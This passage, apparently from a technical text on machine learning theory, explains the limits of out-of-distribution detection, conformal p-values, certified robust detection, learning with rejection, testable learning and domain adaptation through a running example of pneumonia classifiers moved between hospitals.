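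No detector can perfectly separate ID from OOD inputs when the two overlap. Suppose that 40% of the tuberculosis images at hospital B are indistinguishable from images of hospital A's ordinary patients, and that 5% of hospital A's images are ambiguous in this way. Even a detector that handles all other images perfectly must either accept the ambiguous ones and miss 40% of the tuberculosis images, or flag them and raise false alarms on 5% of hospital A's images.

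| Share of tuberculosis patients | Error if it accepts ambiguous images | Error if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 4.95% |
| 30% | 12% | 3.5% |

Flagging is better than accepting if more than one patient in nine has tuberculosis, and worse if fewer do. Hospital A's archive contains no tuberculosis patients, so it can't be used to tell which case applies, and no amount of extra data from hospital A would change that.

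Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition for learning. For every α,

lowest error = (1 − α) × lowest false-alarm rate + α × lowest miss rate,

where each minimum is taken separately over the family of detectors. A detector that accepts everything has no false alarms, and one that flags everything has no misses, so the right-hand side is zero. If the distributions overlap, no single detector achieves both, and the left-hand side is above zero. The unknown α is essential to the argument. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the algorithm knows α in advance.

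Different images can overlap in a classifier's representation, as the dogs and cats did in Li and colleagues' experiment, so a detector that uses only that representation may fail to separate them.

### Why separation alone is not enough

Learning to detect OOD inputs can fail even if no OOD input matches an ID input. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this with a simple family of detectors. Suppose each image has one feature, a number between 0 and 1. All OOD images share one value, which no ID image ever has, and the learner knows everything except that value. A thousand ID images rule out at most a thousand values and leave infinitely many. A detector that accepts all the remaining values misses every OOD image, while one that flags them all can raise a false alarm for nearly every new ID image.

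This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family contains a perfect detector and has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The detectors in the example each flag a single value, so their family has a VC dimension of 1.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that assuming only separation guarantees little. For every algorithm, some separated pair of distributions leads to an expected error of at least about α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are OOD (α = 0.1), this is 9%, compared with 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

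For detectors built from fully connected ReLU networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues prove that separation is sufficient only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays with 256 grey levels and 50,176 pixels technically meet this condition, since there are about 10¹²⁰⁸⁰⁰ possible images. But a detector could then learn simply by accepting the exact images it has already seen, which would take an impossibly large archive. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so measuring it instead of error doesn't remove the difficulty.

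### Conditions that make learning possible

Positive results need further assumptions about where OOD inputs can occur. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. In uniform learning, developers can calculate in advance how many training images are enough, whatever the ID distribution is. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm eventually collects enough images and stops, but developers can't calculate an upper limit on that number beforehand.

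| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width τ separates ID and OOD inputs | Yes | If the ID inputs fit in a region of known size |
| The ID or the OOD density changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | If the ID inputs fit in a region of known size |
| The ID inputs fill a convex region | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
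| The ID inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | Not with two or more features |

The gap assumption is plausible for a photograph of a dog among chest X-rays. The detector accepts every input within τ of a training image and flags the rest. Under this assumption, it never misses an OOD input, because none lies within τ of an ID input. Its false-alarm rate can also be bounded. Suppose the ID images have one feature that spans 10 units, and τ = 0.5. The range divides into 20 stretches of length 0.5, and the detector accepts all of any stretch that contains a training image. With 1,000 training images, the expected false-alarm rate is at most 20 / (1,000e), or 0.7%. With ten features of the same range, however, the calculation uses about 10¹⁸ cells, so the bound is useless for any realistic archive.

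There may be no gap between tuberculosis images and ordinary images. The assumption of gradual change would then require, for example, that tuberculosis images become steadily rarer the more they resemble ordinary ones. Under that assumption, a detector can accept a very small neighbourhood around each training image, because few tuberculosis images can lie that close to it.

If the in-distribution (ID) region is convex, every point between two ID inputs is also ID. For example, if a single lung measurement is normal at 3 and at 5, it must be normal at 4. The detector can therefore accept everything between the lowest and highest training values, and after 999 training images, only 0.2% of new ID images are expected to fall outside that range. With two features, the detector accepts the polygon spanned by the training points. If nearly all patients lie on the edge of a disc, the polygon spanned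 by any finite number of them contains almost none of the others, so the detector rejects nearly all new ID patients.

Fang and colleagues give another condition for cases where there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the range of inputs is bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector can get arbitrarily close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every OOD distribution that may accompany it. Hospital A would need one detector that works for tuberculosis, fractures and whatever else might arrive.

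Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties. This is plausible for photographs of unrelated objects, but a hospital with data only from familiar patients can't check whether there is a gap between them and unfamiliar ones.

### Conformal p-values limit false alarms

Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms requires no assumptions about OOD inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that provides this limit for any detector.

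Hospital A sets aside 999 ordinary images that played no part in building the detector, and scores them. For a new image, it calculates

p = (1 + number of held-out images that score at least as unusual) / (999 + 1).

If nine held-out images score at least as unusual as the new one, p = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. The hospital flags images with p ≤ 0.01. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The false-alarm rate, which is its chance of being among the ten most unusual, is therefore at most 1%.

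The calculation does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. A detector that assigned random scores would have the same 1% false-alarm rate, but it would also flag only 1% of tuberculosis patients. The false-alarm limit also does not carry over to hospital B's new scanner. If the detector scores every image from that scanner as unusual, it may flag all of them. Collecting new held-out images at hospital B would restore the guarantee for patients there.

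The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible sets of held-out images. A hospital has only one set, which may by chance contain too few unusual images. With 999 held-out images and continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, so it lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of sets. Bates and colleagues construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets. To be valid for 90% of sets of 1,000 images, one version of their correction raises a p-value of 0.01 to about 0.017. The hospital can then be 90% confident that the guarantee holds for its own set, but it will flag fewer OOD images at the same threshold.

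If OOD images are rare, many of the flagged images can be false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged images. To keep this expected share at most 10% in a batch of 1,000 images, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.10 × k / 1,000, then flags the k images with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds on average over held-out sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out images.

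With 999 held-out images, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure flags either no images in this batch or at least ten. A single tuberculosis patient's image could therefore go unflagged, however strange it looks. With 9,999 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and the procedure can flag a single image.

Using the same held-out images to compute every p-value invalidates some other tests. One is Fisher's method, which combines all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD input. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5%.

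### Certified detection limits the effect of small disturbances

A detector may correctly flag an OOD image but accept it after a tiny change to the pixels. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) therefore calculate an upper bound on the classifier's confidence over an l-infinity neighbourhood of an OOD image. If the bound is low, no change within that neighbourhood can make the classifier confident.

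The GOOD method uses interval bounds to compute upper limits on the differences between logits, and training lowers these limits on a large collection of outliers. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, one GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 provably gives no class more than 22.7% confidence, even if every pixel changes by up to 0.01. With ten classes, the highest class confidence is always at least 10%.

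Researchers summarise such limits with a guaranteed AUROC, which they calculate by replacing each OOD image's confidence with its upper limit. This is a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC, and the AUROC under the strongest attack they can find is an upper bound.

A GOOD network for house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 against CIFAR-10 photographs when every pixel could change by up to 0.03. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. The guarantee was much weaker for inputs that resembled the training data. A network for handwritten digits had an AUROC of 0.990 against handwritten letters, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033 when every pixel could change by up to 0.3.

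Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 either, where their preferred network and a normally trained network of the same kind both reached 90.1%. This comparison leaves out much of the loss, because interval bounds work well only for fairly shallow networks, which are less accurate than other networks.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) avoid most of this cost in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Their method, ProoD, adds a small second network that estimates the probability q that an image is ID. The final probability of each of the K classes is

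q × (the classifier's probability) + (1 − q) × 1/K.

If the pneumonia classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to "healthy" and q is 0.2, the final probability is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. If interval bounds on the small network prove that q stays below 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, the final confidence there can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, even if an attacker completely controls the classifier's answer. The classifier itself doesn't need interval bounds, so it can have any architecture.

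The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD images and a radius of 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD for this comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD gives a stronger guarantee than GOOD in this test without losing accuracy, though GOOD withstood the researchers' attacks better. On higher-resolution photographs of animals, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was 0.575 against flowers and 0.674 against aircraft.

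ProoD also prevents ReLU networks from growing more and more confident far from their training data. The small network's last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU outputs it receives can't be negative. As these outputs grow, the score for "ID" falls without limit, q approaches zero and every class's probability approaches 1/K. The proof requires at least one of the outputs to keep growing, and Meinke and colleagues found that this happened in every case they checked.

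These guarantees remain too weak for a hospital to rely on. An AUROC of 0.533 is barely above the 0.5 that random guessing gives without an attacker, and Meinke and colleagues report that no method gave a useful provable limit on FPR@95 under attack. Both methods also need OOD images for training. If the small network already classifies a tuberculosis image as in-distribution, its limit on confidence will be too high to offer protection.

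### Learning with rejection

The next two approaches use unlabelled images from hospital B and aim to limit wrong diagnoses there. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider a classifier that may abstain. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and a set of unlabelled test inputs. The test inputs can come from anywhere, and an attacker with full knowledge of the system may choose them.

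The algorithm is guaranteed to give few wrong answers on the test inputs and to reject few inputs from the training distribution. Either guarantee would be trivial alone, since a system could avoid all errors by always abstaining, or avoid all rejections by never abstaining.

An example with one measurement shows how both can hold. Suppose every patient above some unknown threshold has pneumonia and every patient below it is healthy. In 1,000 labelled images from hospital A, the highest measurement for a healthy patient is 0.40 and the lowest for a patient with pneumonia is 0.43. Every threshold in the gap between these values fits the data. The system can safely diagnose anyone outside the gap, because all these thresholds give the same diagnosis, and it abstains on anyone inside. On average, about 0.2% of hospital A's new patients fall into such a gap. An attacker can send any number of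 inputs from the gap, but they cause only rejections, not errors.

For richer families of rules, abstaining wherever any two fitting rules disagree could reject far too many ordinary patients. Goldwasser and colleagues still prove both promises for every family with a finite VC dimension, and state that no such guarantee existed before, even for intervals on a line. Their main result assumes that some rule in the family is correct on every training and test input. They also give guarantees for cases where no rule fits perfectly.

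The algorithm is efficient if developers have an efficient program for finding the rule with the fewest training errors. For many families of rules, including neural networks, no known program does this efficiently in every case. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of rejections at hospital B. If the new scanner moves most patients into the gap, the system will make few errors but send most patients to a radiologist.

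### Testable learning with distribution shift

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) study algorithms that abstain on the whole target distribution rather than on individual inputs. The algorithm first runs a test on labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. If the test passes, the algorithm returns a classifier with a guarantee of low error on the target distribution. Otherwise it reports a shift and gives no guarantee. The definition requires the test to pass with high probability when source and target inputs have the same distribution, so an algorithm cannot simply report a shift every time.

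In the example, the algorithm can count how many of hospital B's patients fall between 0.40 and 0.43. If 5 of 500 do, any threshold in the gap misdiagnoses at most these five, an error rate of 1% on this sample. If 200 do, the error rate could reach 40%, so the algorithm reports a shift. Changes outside this range don't matter; for example, the patients with pneumonia at hospital B could all have much higher measurements than those at hospital A, and the classifier would still be right.

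Earlier theory bounds the error on the target by a distance between the source and target distributions. According to *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), this approach gives efficient algorithms no guarantee without strong assumptions about the target. Klivans and colleagues instead design tests that run efficiently for particular families of rules. The 2024 study extends this work to rules that combine several linear conditions, such as "the first score is above 2 and the second is below 5". It treats the running times of ordinary learning, where source and target are the same, as the best possible.

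Klivans and colleagues also cover cases where no rule in the family is perfect, and prove that their error guarantees are the best possible up to constant factors. The guarantees still require some assumption linking the source labels to the target labels, because the algorithm receives no target labels. Suppose hospital B's scanner adds 0.1 to every measurement. Healthy patients who would have measured 0.35 at hospital A now measure 0.45, and the classifier diagnoses pneumonia. If few patients measure between 0.40 and 0.43, the test in the example still passes, but the certificate is wrong because the correct threshold has moved.

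### Comparing the promises

| Approach | Error it limits | On which data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-values | False alarms | New ID inputs | Held-out and new ID inputs come from the same distribution |
| Certified detection | High confidence after a disturbance | Inputs near a given OOD input | The disturbance stays within the radius |
| Learning with rejection | Wrong answers and unnecessary rejections | Wrong answers on any test inputs, rejections on ID inputs | One rule from a limited family is right for source and target |
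| Testable learning | Wrong answers, if the test passes | The target distribution | A rule from a known family fits source and target |

None of these methods guarantees that hospital B will flag a patient with tuberculosis. Conformal p-values don't limit how many anomalies are missed, and certified detection helps only if the detector already flags the unperturbed image. The guarantees for learning with rejection and testable learning require every patient's correct label to be one of the known classes, which isn't true of a tuberculosis patient.

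The hospital can put an upper limit on how often the detector misses tuberculosis by testing it on images from patients with the disease. If a fixed detector flags all of 60 randomly chosen images from such patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that its miss rate for them is below 5%, because a detector with a miss rate of 5% or more would flag all 60 less than 5% of the time. This works for any disease that the hospital can name and collect images of, but not for one that nobody expected.

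## When adaptation to a new domain can work

Hospital B could adapt the classifier to the new scanner's images instead of sending most of them to radiologists. In **unsupervised domain adaptation**, an algorithm receives labelled examples from the source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution, and must return a classifier with a low error rate on the target. A domain is a distribution together with its correct labels. Hospital B doesn't have to label any images, but the algorithm gets no feedback on whether its answers on the target are right.

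### A bound on the target error

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a bound that underlies many later adaptation methods. The bound applies to binary classifiers from a fixed family, such as all networks with a given architecture.

Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target, and let ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) be the shares of inputs on which h and h′ disagree. Let h* be the member of the family with the lowest combined error on both domains, and call that combined error λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). The proof has three steps:

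1. If h gets a target input wrong, then either h* also gets it wrong or the two disagree. Therefore ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. Let D be the largest difference between the domains in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree. Then ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + D.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong. Therefore ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Combining the steps gives

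ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

Suppose the classifiers use a single measurement and diagnose pneumonia when it exceeds some threshold. At hospital A, the measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and patients with measurements above 5 have pneumonia. Hospital B's scanner adds 1 to every measurement, so the values run from 1 to 11 and the correct threshold is 6. A classifier with a threshold of 4.8 has a source error of 2%.

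Two thresholds give different predictions only for patients between them, so D is the largest difference between the hospitals in the share of patients in any interval. The interval from 0 to 1 contains 10% of hospital A's patients and none of hospital B's, and no interval differs by more, so D = 0.1. Any threshold between 5 and 6 has a combined error of 10%, because raising it adds as many errors at A as it removes at B. No threshold has a lower combined error, so λ = 0.1. The bound on the target error is 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.22. The true target error is 12%, the share of hospital B's patients between 4.8 and 6.

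### Estimating the difference between the domains

Training a second classifier to tell the two hospitals' unlabelled images apart gives an estimate of D. This classifier must be a rule that marks where two of the diagnostic classifiers disagree. If the best such rule correctly identifies the hospital for a fraction a of an equal mix of images, D = 2a − 1. In the example, the rule "hospital A if the value is below 1, otherwise hospital B" is right for 10% of A's patients and all of B's, so a = 0.55 and D = 0.1.

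D is never larger than the total variation distance, which considers every possible event. Ben-David and colleagues point out that total variation can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Estimating D adds a term for sampling error to the bound. With 95% confidence, this term is about 0.19 for 10,000 unlabelled images from each hospital and 0.02 for a million from each. These figures are for thresholds, one of the simplest families, and richer families need more images to keep the term as small.

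For deep networks, D can be so large that the bound is useless. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from two sites. A family that contains this network and a classifier that always gives the same answer has a D above 0.998, so the bound allows an error rate of almost 100%. The pneumonia models' performance fell by much less than that between those sites. A narrower family would have a smaller D, but it might contain no classifier that works well at both hospitals, and then λ would be large.

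### The term that needs target labels

λ includes the error of h* on the target, so nobody can measure it without target labels. Suppose hospital B's measurements run from 1 to 11 because its patients are sicker, while the scanner is the same as hospital A's. The correct threshold is then still 5. Hospital B's unlabelled data look exactly as they did when the scanner added 1.

| | Scanner adds 1 | Patients are sicker |
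|---|---|---|
| Correct threshold at hospital B | 6 | 5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| λ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Target error with the threshold left at 5 | 10% | 0% |
| Target error with the threshold moved to 6 | 0% | 10% |

An algorithm given only the unlabelled data has to make the same choice in both columns, so it will be wrong in one of them. With enough labels from hospital B, it could estimate λ, but it could also measure the target error directly and wouldn't need the bound.

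Work on new adaptation methods often assumes that λ is small or constant. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) takes it to be sufficiently small, and *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) treats it as an irreducible constant and concludes that lowering the other two terms lowers the target error. That conclusion depends on λ staying the same during training. Many methods, including adversarial alignment, lower D by training a network to compute representations that have the same distribution at both hospitals, and changing the representation can also change λ.

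### How aligned representations can swap the classes

Giving every image the same representation aligns two domains perfectly, but then the classifier can't tell the classes apart even at hospital A. Developers therefore look for aligned representations that also keep the source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that such representations still don't guarantee a low target error.

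In their example, source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), and the label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), and the label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both domains.

Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform on (0, 1), so no classifier can tell them apart. But the source inputs with label 1 now lie above 1/2, while the target inputs with label 1 lie below it. For instance, 0.75 represents both a source input of −0.25 with label 1 and a target input of 1.75 with label 0. Any rule that is wrong on a fraction e of the source is therefore wrong on 1 − e of the target, so a rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

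The table gives the terms of the bound for rules that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it.

| | Rule trained on the source | Source error | D | λ | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 1 above −1/2 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| After alignment | 1 above 1/2 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Alignment lowered D from 1 to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1, so the bound is still true and just as uninformative as before. Alignment also broke the covariate shift assumption, which the original problem satisfied because one labelling rule was correct everywhere.

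If hospital B's scanner stored X-rays as negatives, matching the distributions of lung brightness could pair hospital A's pneumonia patients with hospital B's healthy ones. This is because pneumonia makes parts of the lung brighter on an ordinary X-ray and darker on a negative.

### Alignment when the classes change in frequency

Alignment inevitably causes errors under label shift. If the representations have the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier that uses them diagnoses pneumonia equally often at both. With Zech and colleagues' prevalences of 1.2% and 34.2%, its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33%. A classifier that is perfect at hospital A diagnoses pneumonia in 1.2% of hospital B's patients, so it misses the disease in at least 33 of every 100 patients there. Always answering "healthy" gives a combined error of 35.4%, only slightly above the 33%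 minimum.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))².

Here d(Y_S, Y_T) is the distance between the class frequencies of the two domains, and d(Z_S, Z_T) is the distance between their representations. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 to 1, and the bound applies when d(Y_S, Y_T) is at least as large as d(Z_S, Z_T). For the two prevalences and perfect alignment, the bound is 8%, which is weaker than the one from the simple count above. The bound still applies if a separate network computes each hospital's representations.

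Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with adversarial alignment on three datasets of handwritten and photographed digits whose class frequencies differ. Accuracy on the target rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theorem, but alignment could also cause this decline by matching source digits to the wrong target digits.

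Alignment can fail even when both domains have the same class frequencies. In the two-interval example, half of the inputs in each domain have label 1, so the lower bound is zero, but the target error is 100%.

One remedy is to align inputs and labels together, so that pneumonia images match pneumonia images. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) bounds the target error using a distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. Since the target data has no labels, the paper's algorithm gradually assigns guessed labels. These can help if most of them are right. In the example with the two intervals, however, a classifier trained on the aligned source would guess every target label wrong, and with those guesses the joint distributions would appear to match perfectly.

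### Which assumptions are enough

A cleverer algorithm might make better use of the unlabelled target data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what any algorithm can achieve under three common assumptions: the unlabelled distributions are similar (small D), one classifier in the family is good on both domains (small λ), and the shift is a covariate shift.

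| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee adaptation? |
|---|---|
| Small D and small λ | Yes, even if the algorithm ignores the target data |
| Small D and covariate shift | No |
| Small λ and covariate shift | No |

The first row follows from the bound. For the second row, suppose hospital A's measurements are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, all equally common, and all its patients are healthy. Hospital B's measurements are 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.00, also equally common. Any interval contains almost the same share of both groups, so D is only 0.02 for threshold classifiers. No value occurs at both hospitals, so covariate shift holds whatever the labels at hospital B are. Hospital B's patients could all be healthy or all have pneumonia, and the algorithm would receive the same data in both cases, however large the samples were. Any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up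 to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong for at least half of the patients.

The interleaved numbers are artificial, but the covariate shift assumption has the same weakness with real data. Two chest X-rays are practically never identical in every pixel. We therefore can't use a rule that identical images have identical labels to label hospital B's images, unless similar images also tend to have the same label.

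For the third row, adaptation fails most simply when the target contains a kind of input that the source lacks. If hospital A treats only adults and hospital B also treats children, hospital A's data are compatible with any labels for the children. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general proposition that no algorithm that learns only from the source can guarantee a low error for all such labellings.

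Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use an example in which the two ranges overlap. Suppose hospital A's measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Its patients below 2 have pneumonia, those between 2 and 6 are healthy, and those above 6 have pneumonia. Hospital B treats only patients below 2, and their exact values again never occur at hospital A. If hospital B's patients all have pneumonia, diagnosing everyone with pneumonia has a combined error of 4%. If they are all healthy, diagnosing pneumonia only above 6 has a combined error of 2%. In both cases some classifier works well at both hospitals, but the data aren't enough to tell which one it is.

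This example also shows the risk of reweighting, which gives more influence in training to the source examples that most resemble the target. Ordinary training would choose the threshold of 6, which classifies everyone at hospital B as healthy, while reweighting would diagnose them all with pneumonia. Reweighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to 0% if hospital B's patients have pneumonia, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are healthy.

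Adaptation can work with enough data if the number of possible inputs is limited. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases, even under very strong assumptions. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and no more labelled source examples are needed than in ordinary learning. Unlabelled target data can thus provably help, but the number of possible X-rays is far too large for this kind of guarantee.

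### Testing the part that unlabelled data can reveal

In testable learning, an algorithm tests whether the source and target inputs are similar rather than assuming it, and may report a shift instead of returning a classifier. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to neural networks. One of its tests computes a list of features for each input and rejects the target if the average square of any weighted sum of these features is more than slightly larger on the target than on the source.

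The test limits the same kind of disagreement as D. If two functions built from the features nearly agree on the source, their difference is a weighted sum of the features whose average square is small there. If the target passes the test, this average is also small on the target, so the functions nearly agree there too. If a feature is zero for all of hospital A's images but not for all of hospital B's, the test rejects hospital B.

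Rejecting a whole hospital is a crude response when only some of its patients are unfamiliar. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a procedure for turning a test that rejects whole batches into one that tells individual source and target inputs apart. Suppose the test accepts 90% of batches of 500 source inputs and 10% of batches of 500 target inputs. Replacing source inputs with target inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by 80 percentage points over 500 steps, so at least one step must lower it by 0.16 points or more. Applied to the batch at that step, the test can serve as a very weak detector for the one input that changes. This links rejecting whole batches to rejecting individual inputs, but an advantage this small is no use to a hospital by itself.

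### Worst cases and natural data

The impossibility theorems show that every algorithm fails on some labelling, but not that such labellings are common. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. They assume covariate shift and a known probability distribution over combinations of source, target and labelling rule, and measure an algorithm's average error.

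Suppose 10% of hospital B's patients have measurements that never occurred at hospital A. In nine out of ten comparable moves between hospitals, these unfamiliar patients all have pneumonia, and in the tenth they are all healthy. An algorithm that diagnoses them all with pneumonia has an error rate of 10% in the worst case and 1% on average. Dong and colleagues measure the difficulty by the uncertainty that remains about the target labels once the algorithm has seen all its data. In this example, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits for each unfamiliar patient and zero for the rest, an average of 0.047 bits. They prove that this average sets a lower limit on every algorithm's error. If the two outcomes were equally common, the average uncertainty would rise to 0.1 bits, and no algorithm could have an average error below 5%.

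This describes most natural data better than interleaved numbers do, and it explains how adaptation can often succeed without a worst-case guarantee. But it requires probabilities, which a company could estimate if it had installed the same classifier at fifty hospitals and checked the results. The company still couldn't confirm from unlabelled images that a fifty-first hospital resembles the others in the way that matters. Theory for models that adapt during use needs a similar premise. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the objective computed without labels is sufficiently aligned with the true loss.

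Shifted measurements like these are ordinary, and no algorithm can tell from the unlabelled images alone whether the scanner or sicker patients caused the shift. Images of the same test object from both machines might show which. Treatment records could also help, since 50% of hospital B's patients have pneumonia if the scanner caused the shift and 60% if the patients are sicker.

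## Adapting a model before deployment

Each adaptation method assumes a particular kind of shift and can make the model worse under another. If hospital B has a different mix of patients, its engineers can reweight hospital A's labelled images. If pneumonia is more common at hospital B, they can estimate the new prevalence and adjust the model's probabilities. If a new scanner changes how the images look, they have to retrain the network to handle the difference.

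### Reweighting for a different mix of patients

Importance weighting, which Shimodaira analysed in 2000, corrects for covariate shift. It multiplies the loss on each source example by the density ratio

w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x),

which is how much more probable the input is at hospital B than at hospital A. The weighted average loss on hospital A's data then estimates the average loss at hospital B.

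Suppose children make up 10% of hospital A's patients and 50% of hospital B's, and each group looks the same at both hospitals. A child's image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and an adult's gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. In a test on 1,000 labelled images from hospital A, the model misdiagnoses 45 of 900 adults and 25 of 100 children, an error rate of 7%. The weighted error rate is (45 × 0.56 + 25 × 5) / 1,000 = 15%, the error rate hospital B should expect.

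The same weights can make training focus on children. This helps if reducing errors on one group increases errors on the other. A large network that fits every training image perfectly has no such trade-off, so weighting may change it very little.

A few large weights can ruin the estimate. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the number of unweighted examples that a weighted sample is worth:

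effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, the 1,000 images have an effective sample size of 360. If children made up only 1% of hospital A's patients, the sample would contain ten children with a weight of 50 each, and the effective sample size would be only 40. One more misdiagnosed child would raise the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points. Capping the weights at 10 would make the estimate vary less, but children would have a sixth of the total weight instead of half.

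If hospital A treats no children, weighting cannot help, because there are no labelled images of children to weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the formal condition that every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source.

A new scanner breaks this condition. Engineers can estimate density ratios by training a classifier on equal numbers of images from both hospitals. If the classifier gives an image from hospital A a probability p of coming from hospital B, the image's weight is p / (1 − p). But with a classifier as accurate as Zech and colleagues' network, nearly all of hospital A's images would get weights close to zero, and the few that resembled hospital B's would dominate training. Importance weighting therefore works better for a change in patients' ages than for a change of scanner.

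### Reweighted prediction sets

Density ratios can also correct a model's uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It scores each held-out labelled image, for example by one minus the probability that the model gives the correct class, and finds a threshold that 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) weights each held-out score by the density ratio before finding the threshold.

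Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 for adults and from 0 to 1 for children. With 10% children, the threshold is 0.47. At hospital B, where half the patients are children, the sets would contain the right label for 95% of adults but only 47% of children, an average of 71%. Reweighting raises the threshold to 0.8, which brings the average back to 90%. But more patients then get both labels, because any label with a probability of at least 0.2 now enters the set. Coverage also remains uneven, at 100% for adults and 80% for children.

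The calculation also includes the new image's weight and treats its score as infinite. If the 100 held-out images include only one of a child, with a weight of 50, a new child's image accounts for a third of the total weight. No finite threshold can then cover 90% of the weight, so the prediction set contains both labels, which preserves the guarantee but gives the doctor no information.

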